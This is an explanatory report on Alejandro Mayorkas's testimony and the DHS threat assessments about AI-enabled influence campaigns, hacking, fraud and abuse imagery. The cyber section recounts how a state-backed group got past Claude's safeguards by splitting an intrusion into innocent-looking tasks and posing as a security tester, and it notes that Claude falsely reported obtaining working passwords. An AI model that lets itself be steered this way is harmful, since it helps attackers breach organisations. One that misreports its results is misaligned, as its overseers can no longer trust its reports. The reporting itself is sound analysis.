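# Alejandro Mayorkas's Testimony to Congress and the Homeland Threat Assessments on AI-Enabled Threats

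## The hearings, the assessments and the place of AI in them

Alejandro Mayorkas was US Secretary of Homeland Security from February 2021 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request, reached the general public about halfway through that term. In 2023 Mayorkas began telling Congress that AI could make several existing threats worse, and the department gave similar warnings in its annual threat reports.

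Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its roughly 260,000 employees guard the borders, screen air passengers, respond to disasters, protect the president and investigate crimes such as smuggling and child exploitation. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian computer networks and critical infrastructure. Mayorkas was a federal prosecutor before he headed the US immigration service from 2009 to 2013 and served as deputy secretary of DHS from 2013 to 2016, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's official transcript, *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* (2023).

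A secretary with five minutes to speak has to cover fentanyl, hurricanes, ransomware, migration and terrorism, so a subject that gets one sentence in the testimony may still have a whole office working on it.

### Testimony and assessments

Mayorkas's best-known warnings about AI date from the autumn of 2023, when he appeared at two threats hearings. At these yearly sessions, the homeland security secretary, the FBI director and the head of the National Counterterrorism Center answer a committee's questions about dangers to the country. Each hearing produces several kinds of text, some more authoritative than others.

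Written testimony is the prepared statement that a witness files with the committee. Mayorkas submitted his on behalf of the whole workforce. Although the statement is his, many offices appear to have contributed to it, since it contains arrest totals, grant programs, lists of new boards and task forces, and requests that Congress renew expiring legal powers. Spoken testimony is shorter. At the House hearing, the witnesses took an oath, had five minutes each to summarize their statements, and then answered questions. Only during the questioning could members press Mayorkas on the basis for a claim. Members may also send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing after the hearing.

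A Homeland Threat Assessment is a public report by DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis on the main threats the department expects in the coming year. The 2024 edition appeared in September 2023. Mayorkas opened both of his autumn statements by citing it, and said it covered public safety, border and immigration, critical infrastructure, and economic security. The department treats AI as something that makes other threats worse, rather than as a fifth subject.

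The testimony doesn't independently support warnings that also appear in the assessment, because the same department produced both. An annual assessment also goes out of date quickly. Mayorkas told both committees that the world had changed in the weeks since publication, because Hamas had attacked Israel on 7 October.

Mayorkas's written testimony uses "likely" as intelligence analysts do, to mark a judgment about probability. The word appears four times in the two paragraphs on hostile states, and Mayorkas attaches no number to it. Readers can tell that the department thought an outcome more probable than not, but not by how much.

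### From March to November 2023

On 28 March 2023, Mayorkas told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI can be a weapon in the wrong hands. On 21 April, he gave a speech that named AI and China as challenges for the department. The speech was not testimony, but it is a useful sign of priorities. He also appeared at a budget hearing that April and another in April 2024. The 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment came out in September 2023, and the threats hearings followed on 31 October in the Senate and 15 November in the House.

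Mayorkas's thirteen-page statement for the Senate hearing, *Threats to the Homeland* (2023), mentions AI in four places. Two weeks later, he gave the House committee nearly the same text, titled *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* (2023). The passages on AI match, except that the first version says President Biden's executive order on AI came out "this week" and the second says "last month". The two therefore count as one statement.

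AI first appears in the part on hostile states, in one sentence about foreign influence. According to that sentence, AI tools will likely help foreign governments produce better and cheaper synthetic content, meaning text, images and audio made by AI. The next mention is in a list of new forms of online exploitation, which includes child sexual abuse material "developed by AI". A five-paragraph section on emerging threats follows and is almost entirely about AI. The last passage is about weapons of mass destruction, particularly the possibility that someone could use AI to misuse synthetic genetic material and make a biological weapon.

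The five-paragraph section is by far the longest of these, but counting all of it would overstate AI's share of the threat testimony, because most of it describes AI as a tool for DHS. Mayorkas wrote there about screening cargo, spotting goods made with forced labor, finding fentanyl shipments and setting rules for the department's own use of face recognition. On harm, he wrote a general sentence that misuse can create "real security challenges", mentioned an advisory council's work on malicious uses, and listed duties under the executive order. He did not explain one of those duties, combating AI-related theft of intellectual property.

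The specific warnings also differ in how firmly Mayorkas put them:

| Subject | Space in the written testimony | How Mayorkas put it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | One sentence | A forecast: AI tools "will likely help" |
| Child sexual abuse material | A phrase in a list | A fact: new forms have "emerged and grown exponentially" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Two sentences, within a request to Congress | A possibility that DHS was to help evaluate and reduce |

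None of the three includes a case or a figure for AI. The growth claim covers a group of offenses that also includes live-streamed abuse and financial sextortion (extorting money by threatening to release sexual images), so it does not measure the AI-made material alone.

AI does not appear in the statement's pages on terrorism or in its full section on cyber threats, which covers ransomware, the Russian compromise of the software supplier SolarWinds, and flaws in open-source code. Its absence from the cyber section is odder, since Mayorkas reported later in the same document that the executive order had assigned DHS work on AI in cyberspace and critical infrastructure.

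### What the committees asked

Senators asked mostly about the border, the Hamas attack and hate crimes. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, submitted a question about AI for the record.

According to the complete official transcript of the House hearing, Mayorkas referred to AI twice in his opening remarks. He spent one sentence on compromising deepfake images, which he said can ruin a young person's life, and one clause on guarding against the use of AI to develop biological weapons. (A deepfake is synthetic content that shows a real person doing or saying what they did not.) The word "deepfake" does not appear in his written testimony. He also left foreign influence, the first AI warning in that testimony, out of his spoken remarks. Quotations of Mayorkas on AI from that day therefore need to specify whether they come from the spoken or the written version.

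After that, none of the 31 members who questioned the witnesses asked about AI, and no witness mentioned it in an answer. The hearing ran from 9:02 a.m. to 2:59 p.m., with a recess for votes.

The chairman, Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, had opened with five concerns: the southwest border, terrorism and hostile states, antisemitism, cyberattacks, and the Chinese Communist Party. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat, listed several of his own and noted that a presidential election was less than a year away, but neither man mentioned AI.

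The other witnesses did not mention AI. Christine Abizaid, who directed the National Counterterrorism Center, kept to terrorism, so her omission means little. FBI Director Christopher Wray is a better comparison, because the FBI works closely with Mayorkas's department and the two men described much the same threats to the same committee that morning. Wray's prepared statement covered foreign influence, the sexual exploitation of children and weapons of mass destruction, the three subjects to which Mayorkas had attached a specific AI warning, without mentioning AI.

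A few exchanges came close to the subject of AI. Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, asked what would happen if Congress failed to make the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (the CWMD Office) permanent. Mayorkas had linked the office to AI in his opening remarks shortly before, but he answered Carter by describing how, within the previous two days, a local police officer wearing a DHS-supplied detector had found abandoned radiological material in an unsafe place. Asked to defend the office on the spot, he cited an actual incident rather than AI-assisted weapons, which were still a prospect.

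Four other members asked about cyberattacks or cyber defense. Andrew Garbarino of New York asked about Iranian hackers and the FBI's shortage of cyber staff relative to China. Robert Menendez of New Jersey also asked about groups backed by Iran. Yvette Clarke of New York asked about overlapping rules for reporting incidents, and Dale Strong of Alabama asked about FBI training in Huntsville. Any of these questions could have led to AI. Dan Bishop, a North Carolina Republican, used the phrase "foreign malign influence", the government's term for covert or deceptive efforts by other states to sway opinion, but he was asking about migrants and street protests.

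After the hearing, two members sent Mayorkas written questions about seizures of Iranian oil tankers, the vetting of Afghan evacuees, border crossers on the terrorist watch list, and ransomware, but none about AI. The House Committee on Homeland Security published the hearing transcript in 2024 with a note under each question that no response had arrived.

Most of the hearing dealt with the border and Mayorkas's position as secretary. Michael Guest of Mississippi repeatedly asked what number of daily crossings would count as a bad day, but Mayorkas did not give one. Clay Higgins of Louisiana said he had already filed articles of impeachment and was done with the secretary. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia told Mayorkas to resign or face impeachment "very, very soon". Thompson said the hearing was the secretary's 27th appearance before Congress since his confirmation. Members spent much of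 the remaining time on the war in the Middle East, domestic extremism and the renewal of a foreign surveillance law.

Each member had about five minutes, the Hamas attack was less than six weeks old, and the majority was preparing a case against Mayorkas, so the members' silence on AI doesn't show how seriously they took the threat. It does limit what the testimony can support, because Mayorkas volunteered his warnings and no House member tested them. Nobody asked him which governments were already using AI in influence campaigns, how much AI-made abuse material investigators were finding, or why DHS thought AI would help someone build a biological weapon.

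### The hearings of November 2024

The next assessment, for 2025, appeared in October 2024. The threats hearings due that November would have been the natural place to question Mayorkas about it, but he and Wray declined to testify in public.

Such appearances had been nearly routine. In 2023 Thompson could recall only one exception on the House side, during the previous administration. Senator Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, objected strongly and said the refusal broke with more than fifteen years of practice. His criticism was harder to attribute to party politics because he belonged to the president's own party. DHS replied that it had offered the committee a classified briefing and had already given the public a good deal of unclassified information, including the new assessment.

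The reply has some merit, since officials in a closed session can discuss sources and cases that they cannot describe in public. But a published assessment does not allow for follow-up questions, and outsiders cannot check what officials say in a classified briefing. Mayorkas left office two months later.

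## Foreign influence campaigns and synthetic content

Mayorkas's written testimony of autumn 2023 included one sentence on the use of AI in foreign influence campaigns. The reasoning behind it is in the assessment DHS had published a few weeks earlier.

A government that wants to covertly sway opinion in another country needs fluent writers, images or recordings, accounts or websites that look local, and an audience. Fluent writers cost money, and clumsy English can give a campaign away. DHS's *Homeland Threat Assessment* for 2024 argued that generative AI removes much of this difficulty by quickly producing an "endless supply" of better and more idiomatic text, so a campaign can publish more and look more credible. Cheap synthetic images and audio add to the effect. The 2025 edition added that AI lowers the technical skill a campaign needs and helps hostile states personalize messages for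 particular audiences, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

Nearly all of this concerns producing content, which still has to reach people. Chinese and Iranian operatives prepared deepfakes in the closing weeks of the 2020 US election campaign but never released them, according to CNN (2024). Some American officials who saw the intelligence concluded that neither country could yet use deepfakes to serious effect. The episode shows that a government can prepare synthetic content without releasing it, but it is a poor guide to what either state could do by 2024, because the tools have since become easier to use and need fewer samples to copy a voice or a face.

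### From the assessment to the testimony

Mayorkas kept the core of the forecast almost word for word and dropped most of what surrounded it.

| | 2024 assessment (September 2023) | Written testimony (October and November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What hostile states do | "spread mis-, dis-, and malinformation" | "conduct malign influence campaigns" |
| Confidence | AI tools "probably will help" | AI tools "will likely help" |
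| What AI gives them | Low-cost synthetic text, images and audio "with higher quality" | "higher quality low-cost, synthetic text, image, and audio-based content" |
| Countries | Russia, China and Iran, as the most sophisticated | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as hostile states in general |
| The 2024 election | A likely target, with a separate box on it | Absent from the passage |
| Examples of AI use | One Chinese, one Russian | None |

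The change between "probably" and "likely" makes no difference, because the words mean the same thing in intelligence writing. Leaving out the examples does matter, because a senator who read only the testimony would have taken hostile states' use of AI for a prediction. DHS had already reported in the assessment's summary that these states "are using AI" to make their campaigns more believable.

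The assessment referred to misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, while Mayorkas referred to "malign influence campaigns". DHS defined misinformation as false or misleading information, whatever the intent, and disinformation as the deliberate form of it. It defined malinformation as "otherwise verifiable information" that an adversary uses maliciously, for example by taking it out of context, so the assessment's category included true statements. Mayorkas's phrase describes what a foreign government does rather than the kind of content it spreads. He did not explain the change, but his wording was easier to defend to members of Congress who suspected the department of policing speech.

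According to Rev's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Hearing Part 1 Transcript* (2023), Mayorkas left AI-assisted influence campaigns out of his spoken opening statement in the Senate, as he later did in the House.

### The cases, country by country

DHS's Chinese example in the 2024 edition dates from April 2023, when a news site controlled by the Chinese government used a generative AI platform to push a false claim that the United States was running a laboratory in Kazakhstan to make biological weapons for use against China. The site was repeating a claim that had circulated before. DHS did not mention AI when it described China's other activity through state media, proxies and coordinated fake accounts.

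DHS's Russian example is a deepfake video disparaging President Biden and other Western leaders, which a social media account of RT, the state broadcaster, made and shared in June 2023. DHS wrote that Russian actors had used new AI technology only "in select cases". Most of the Russian activity it listed used older methods (traditional media, covert websites, bots and trolls), and much of it was meant to reduce American support for Ukraine.

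Both examples involve outlets with open ties to a government, and DHS gave no audience figures for either. It also reported that hundreds of websites had used a chatbot to generate content, some of it false or misleading, but did not link those sites as a group to any state. This was weak evidence that AI was making covert campaigns more convincing.

The 2025 edition has a better example. Russian actors had used generative AI to build fake websites that looked like real US news outlets, according to Reuters reporter Hesson in *Russia, Iran, China expected to use AI*. This is close to what Mayorkas had described, because readers of such a site cannot tell who is behind it. The edition's other Russian example, amplifying stories about migrants, does not depend on AI.

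DHS expected China to keep using generative AI to widen the reach of its influence campaigns. Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High* adds that China's targets had included US disaster response, and that targeting it could slow recovery and endanger emergency workers. The article describes AI as one of several technologies that improve Chinese operations in general and doesn't link it to a specific incident.

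Iran is the weakest example of AI-enabled influence. In the 2024 edition, DHS mentioned Iran's use of social media and fake websites. The 2025 example is Iranians who posed as activists online and encouraged protests over the war in Gaza, which anyone with an ordinary account can do. AI might have helped with the English, but neither Hesson nor Security Management reported that it did.

### The election analysis of May 2024

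Between the two assessments, on 17 May 2024, DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis sent state and local officials a bulletin on generative AI and the coming election. The bulletin was not public and became known because journalists obtained it. The department's analysts went further than Mayorkas had, expecting AI to give "both domestic and foreign threat actors" better opportunities to interfere, according to Margolin and Pezenik's ABC News report, *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* (2024).

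The analysts described fake audio or video telling voters that a polling station had closed or that voting hours had changed. They said timing can matter as much as content, since officials need time to correct a false report. A deepfake released at the right moment might also provoke violence. According to CNN, the analysts noted that some violent extremists had shown more interest in generative AI and had shared guides to using it. The analysts thought a large-scale attack on the election "less likely", because the voting system is decentralized and the risk of detection is high.

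Their clearest example of AI in an American election was domestic. In January 2024, a robocall that used AI to imitate Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans magician told CNN he had made it for a political consultant working for Dean Phillips, a Democratic challenger to Biden.

Other agencies gave similar warnings. In April, CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a guide on Chinese, Russian and Iranian campaigns that used generative AI, according to Nextgov's *Foreign adversaries using AI to push disinformation, crumble election process, US warns* (2024). Two days before the DHS bulletin, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that AI had already let foreign actors produce tailored and authentic-looking messages faster and at greater scale. CISA's *Risk in Focus*, a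 briefing for election officials, was more restrained, saying that generative AI would probably bring no new risks in 2024 but might amplify existing ones.

Clint Watts, who headed Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told CNN that Chinese operatives were trying new things but did not understand American audiences as well as the Russians had in 2015 or 2016. If he was right, China mainly lacked knowledge of what Americans care about, and fluent text only partly makes up for that.

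### Rand Paul and the free speech objection

Critics' main objection to official warnings about false content is that once a security agency treats such content as a threat, it will pressure the companies that host it, and the companies will then take down lawful posts by Americans. This objection applies however well AI works. Limiting the warnings to foreign campaigns only partly protects those posts, since the campaigns often repeat what Americans are already saying, as when Russian campaigns amplified stories about migration.

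Senator Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, made this argument to Mayorkas on 31 October 2023. He began by comparing DHS and the FBI to the agencies that the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry in the 1970s, found had spied on Americans such as Martin Luther King Jr. He also cited a ruling that month by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing social media companies.

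Paul asked whether DHS was still meeting those companies to discuss content moderation. Mayorkas replied that the department, together with other agencies, had met them periodically to describe threats to the country, not to tell them to take content down. Paul asked whether a discussion of vaccine efficacy was such a threat, and Mayorkas said it was not. He added that DHS no longer took part in such meetings, which Paul attributed to a court order. Wray, who said the FBI still had some contact with the companies, pointed out that the Supreme Court had suspended the order.

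Paul wanted to know whether officials had discussed particular content with the companies, while Mayorkas denied that they had ordered its removal. Both could be right, since an official can point out a post and leave the decision to the company, which may still feel pressure because of who is calling. Paul finally asked whether DHS staff had ever discussed constitutionally protected speech with the companies. Mayorkas gave the same answer as Wray, who had said that to his knowledge his agents had complied with the law. That answer did not establish whether such discussions had taken place. AI did not come up in the exchange.

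The judges also struggled to say where contact becomes coercion. According to Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts' Rulings*, a commentary hostile to the lawsuit, the Fifth Circuit first found that CISA had not coerced anyone, then reissued its opinion a few weeks later with one paragraph changed to find, without explanation, that it had.

On 26 June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs, two states and several individuals, lacked standing, the legal right to bring the suit. The legal journalist Amy Howe explains Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that government pressure would soon cause a platform to restrict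 one of them. They failed to show this because the platforms had moderated similar posts before the officials stepped in and continued to do so after official contacts had "slowed to a trickle". Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, would have ruled that the White House coerced Facebook into censoring at least one plaintiff.

The majority never decided whether officials had broken the law, so Mayorkas could not claim the ruling as vindication. The dissent did not refute him either, because its central example was the White House's treatment of Facebook rather than anything DHS did.

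The Trump administration settled the lawsuit in March 2026. Under the consent decree, CISA and two health agencies may not threaten social media companies with punishment to make them remove protected speech, and may not direct or veto their moderation decisions. According to Particle News, the decree runs for ten years, covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and official posts by the two states on five platforms, and includes no admission of wrongdoing. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* presents the settlement more broadly, as the end of a censorship campaign. Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026) explains that agencies may still give companies information to use as they wish, which is roughly what Mayorkas said DHS had been doing. The parties also agreed that labels such as "misinformation" or "malinformation" do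 not remove speech's constitutional protection.

The objection is strongest for AI when a warning is vague. The term "synthetic content" covers both a fake recording that gives voters the wrong polling hours, which few people would defend, and an AI-made parody of a president, which is political speech. The May 2024 bulletin was less open to the objection than the broadly worded assessments because it gave specific examples of deception about voting and went to state and local officials, who could correct false reports themselves.

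### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Mayorkas predicted that AI would help hostile states make better and cheaper content, but he did not predict that it would change anyone's vote. His prediction has proved right. Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. The evidence comes from only one site, but it shows a working campaign benefiting from AI in the way DHS had described.

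Evidence that such content mattered much in the 2024 elections is harder to find. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that about half of the cases they examined from around the world involved no intent to deceive. They argued that fakes similar to the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and checkers can easily miss AI-written text. DHS's published examples did not show Iran using AI, but in August 2024 OpenAI shut down ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation was using to write about the US election. OpenAI also saw little impact, as most of the operation's social media posts had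 drawn few or no likes, shares or comments.

By the November 2026 midterms, AI-made political content had become common, and much of it came from American campaigns. Nieman Lab (November 2026), in "Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...", reported that spending on such ads was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran about 90% of the ads. Mayorkas did not anticipate this domestic use in his sentence on hostile states. The May 2024 bulletin came closer by naming domestic actors, but it concerned disruption and violence, not the parties' own advertising. A count of paid ads cannot pick up covert foreign accounts, so the figures do not show that foreign governments had lost interest.

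### The federal offices after January 2025

Foreign influence campaigns in 2026 are harder to document because the Trump administration closed or cut back most of the offices that tracked them. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation that April. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

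The administration argued that this kind of work had become a cover for censoring Americans, a charge President Trump had made in an executive order on his first day back in office. The closures went well beyond what was needed to address Paul's complaint about meetings with social media companies, since an office can study foreign campaigns and publish its findings without asking a platform to remove anything. Critics would answer that an official label of "foreign disinformation" itself puts pressure on platforms.

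DHS stopped publishing its own threat reports as well. Newswav's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office*, which appeared during the Iran war, reported that the department had also issued no terrorism advisory since June 2025.

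## Cyberattacks, fraud and sexual exploitation

In the cyber section of his written testimony of autumn 2023, Mayorkas expected ransomware attacks on American networks to increase in both the near and the long term, but his forecast did not mention AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He believed that victims were not reporting many of the attacks, and he attributed the criminals' success to "effective business models". His spoken remarks had one sentence on hacking, which also did not mention AI. It described states and lone individuals who use computer code to steal data, shut down infrastructure and extort ransoms.

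In one of those business models, described in the 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment, some developers lease their ransomware to other criminals, often for a small fee or a share of the ransom, so people with little technical skill can carry out attacks. Unskilled criminals could therefore already use ransomware before generative AI arrived, which matters for judging what AI could add.

### The forecasts in the assessments

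DHS warned about AI-enabled hacking in its Homeland Threat Assessments. An intruder usually has to find a weakness in a network, get in, run malicious software (malware), and steal data or disrupt a service before being stopped. The two editions covered different parts of this process.

| Stage of an attack | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | No specific claim about AI | Less time and effort to scan for vulnerabilities |
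| Getting in | AI helps spies trick people into giving up information | Quicker phishing e-mails and somewhat better tools for exploiting flaws |
| Building malware | Attackers "have begun testing" AI-developed malware | Small improvements |
| The attack as a whole | Larger, faster and harder to detect | Greater speed and scale |

In the 2024 edition, DHS made its main claim more strongly in the summary than in the chapter on critical infrastructure. The summary says attackers already "use AI to develop new tools and accesses" and so reach more victims. According to the chapter, they had only begun testing AI-developed malware and AI-assisted programming, which had "the potential" to make attacks larger, faster and more evasive. The chapter is the better guide because it describes what attackers were doing. Nextgov's *Nation-state actors are exploiting AI for discord and attacks, DHS warns*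 (2023) carried both versions. The line under its headline says accessible AI "could enable" larger attacks, while its opening paragraphs say new technologies "are allowing" them.

The chapter also lists pipelines and railways among the targets on which attackers were testing these tools. DHS gave no attacker, victim or date, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had tried AI-made malware on an American pipeline. On the same page, DHS did name Killnet, a pro-Russian criminal group, and a US airport that the group said it had attacked in March 2022. Its most specific statement about AI was that hostile governments, "most notably" China's, were developing generative AI programs to support malware attacks and similar activity.

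For 2025, DHS expected attackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their malware, vulnerability scanning and exploit tools, and to improve their social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). In its coverage of the 2025 assessment, MeriTalk reported no AI-assisted break-ins, but it did report two kinds of misuse that DHS said had already happened. People had bypassed the rules that keep chatbots from giving out dangerous information or sensitive data, and they had tampered with open-source data used to train AI models. Both are attacks on AI systems, so they are poor evidence that AI was improving attacks on ordinary networks.

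The main counterargument is that AI also helps defenders. Representative Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, thought it had so far helped them more than attackers. Her written statement appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request* (2024), the transcript of an April 2024 hearing with Mayorkas. She explained that conventional security software looks for known malicious code, so a hacker can get past it by changing a small part of the code, whereas AI tools can learn a network's normal activity and flag anything unusual. DHS suggested in the 2025 edition that more automation could also relieve overworked security staff.

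That advantage depends on having the money and people to use such tools. In the 2024 edition, DHS described school districts as a near-constant target for ransomware because their technology budgets were tight. A small school district cannot afford the AI-based monitoring that a large bank can buy, but the same attacker can target both.

### Whether "incrementally" was right

AI companies were also using the word "incremental" when DHS chose it. In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The company said that GPT-4, then its leading model, offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what existing tools could do. The groups had mostly used it to research targets, translate documents, fix code and draft phishing messages. Google reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarial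 Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). Government-backed hackers were using Gemini to work faster, but Google had not seen them develop new capabilities with it.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to do work that would earlier have taken a team. The criminal stole data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and used the AI to help decide which data to take and how much money to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

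*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a second case, an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by breaking the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm running tests. They used Claude to target about 30 organizations and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

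Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account, and the company has a commercial interest in showing how powerful its models are. Its report also included evidence against full automation, since Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Even so, the AI carried out most of the intrusion, which went beyond the better tools for human hackers that DHS had forecast.

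"Incrementally" was therefore a fair description of most AI-assisted hacking known in early 2025, but too weak for the leading cases by that autumn. The forecast covered one year, and events have since gone well beyond it. In "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks", CyberScoop (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

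The British findings match the 2024 edition better than the 2025 one. "Larger-scale" and "faster" describe what happened in 2026 quite well, even though DHS had little evidence for them in 2023. "More evasive" has less support, since ordinary precautions would still have stopped nearly all the attacks. "Not novel" should not reassure anyone with an unpatched server, because an old method can do more damage than before if an attacker can try it on thousands of networks at once.

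Tests of the newest models suggest that technique is changing as well. In "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date", the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that testers had hardened without deliberately planting a way in. Both models broke in without help in every completed run and did original security research to do so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network until April 2026.

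The conditions favored the models because the testers had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might notice the intrusion and shut it down. But going from no successes to complete success within one year is a large improvement, and at $168 an attacker could afford many failures.

### Fraud

The record contains very little about AI and fraud. Mayorkas did not connect the two in his written or spoken testimony in autumn 2023. In his written testimony for the April 2024 budget hearing, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security transcript, he noted that the Secret Service investigates identity theft, computer fraud and other financial crimes, but again did not link these crimes to AI. His only reference there to criminal or hostile use of AI in general was a promise to protect the public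 from "any harm its irresponsible or adversarial use might cause".

DHS devoted a full page of the 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment to financially motivated cyberattacks without mentioning AI. It reported that victims lost more than $2.7 billion in 2022 to schemes in which criminals take over a company's e-mail account and use it to order payments to themselves. It also listed ransomware groups' recent innovations, such as encrypting only parts of each file to save time and avoid detection. DHS did discuss AI-assisted deception in the same edition, but under espionage.

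The 2025 edition came closer to addressing fraud. According to MeriTalk, DHS warned that generative AI was reducing the time and resources needed to produce phishing e-mails, which criminals use to steal money as well as secrets. DHS also thought that people's success in bypassing chatbot safeguards might matter for companies that hold personal data, especially in health care and finance. Neither point is a forecast that AI impersonation would lead to financial losses.

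This was a real omission by 2024, because a well-known case was already public when Mayorkas gave his budget testimony. Two months earlier, in February, Hong Kong police had described how a finance employee joined a video call on which the company's chief financial officer and all the other colleagues were deepfakes, and made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. The engineering firm Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

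An employee who receives a suspicious e-mail can call the sender or ask for a video meeting, but cheap voice and face cloning makes both checks less reliable. The employee in Hong Kong had suspected the first message, but the video call removed the doubt. Defenses that do not depend on recognizing a face, such as calling back on a known number or requiring a second person's approval, still work.

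Later figures support concern about AI fraud, though it accounts for a small share of reported losses. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2025 put total reported losses at nearly $21 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. About 22,000 complaints involved AI, with losses of roughly $893 million, or a little over 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message or cloned a voice. Many victims never file a complaint.

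Losses from the e-mail schemes that DHS singled out were about $2.8 billion in 2024, almost the same as in 2022, although chatbots that could write fluent phishing messages had spread widely in between. Ransomware payments fell by about a third in 2024, from a record in 2023, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Police operations against the largest groups and victims' growing refusal to pay seem to have mattered more that year than any help criminals got from AI. Better phishing messages do not automatically produce larger losses, because the thief still has to get the money out through a bank or an exchange.

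### Child sexual abuse material and deepfakes

Of the three subjects in this section, sexual exploitation is the only one on which Mayorkas himself warned Congress about AI. His written testimony mentioned AI-made child sexual abuse material in a phrase that did not explain how offenders produce it. Some AI images show children who do not exist. Offenders make others by turning photographs of real children, which they may have copied from a school website or social media, into sexual images.

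Both kinds make investigators' work harder. Mayorkas told the committees that a DHS program had identified or rescued more than 11,000 child victims since 2011, using traditional detective work and new technology to work out who they were. A realistic synthetic image can send investigators looking for a child who does not exist and delay their search for real victims. Mayorkas did not make this argument, although it would have explained why AI was relevant to that passage.

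"Compromising deepfake images can exploit and ruin the life of a young person," Mayorkas told the Senate, according to Rev, and he repeated the sentence in the House two weeks later. It came between a sentence on hacking and one on extreme weather, and he gave no example or explanation. "Young person" could mean a child or a college student, and the offender could be a stranger demanding money or a classmate. The written passage covers only children, so it overlaps with his spoken warning but is not the same.

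Near the end of the first part of the Senate hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Wray, the FBI director, about online child exploitation. Ossoff was concerned that the problem was growing faster than the FBI's ability to respond, and said the bureau had not answered a letter that he and Senator Marsha Blackburn had sent in September. Wray promised a reply and described a two-week operation that had located 59 child victims of sex trafficking and 59 other missing children. Neither man mentioned AI. Mayorkas did not join in, although he had raised deepfakes less than three hours earlier and his department also investigates child exploitation.

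Mayorkas's main answer to the problem was prevention. He told Congress in 2023 that DHS would soon start Know2Protect, which he called the federal government's first national public awareness campaign on online child exploitation. It would teach children, parents and other trusted adults how to recognize and report abuse. DHS launched it on 17 April 2024, the day after the budget hearing. In his testimony for that hearing, Mayorkas asked for $21 million more for child exploitation investigations and said DHS would use AI to combat these crimes. He did not say how much of the increase would go toward AI-made images.

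A campaign like this can teach a teenager not to send pictures to a stranger, or persuade a frightened victim to ask for help. It gives much less protection against deepfakes, because an offender needs only an ordinary photograph that someone else may have posted.

Some evidence on AI-made material was available when Mayorkas testified. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, reported that more than 20,000 AI-generated images had been posted to one dark web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. This was solid evidence of a new problem, but a count from one forum could not establish the exponential growth that Mayorkas had claimed for the new forms of exploitation.

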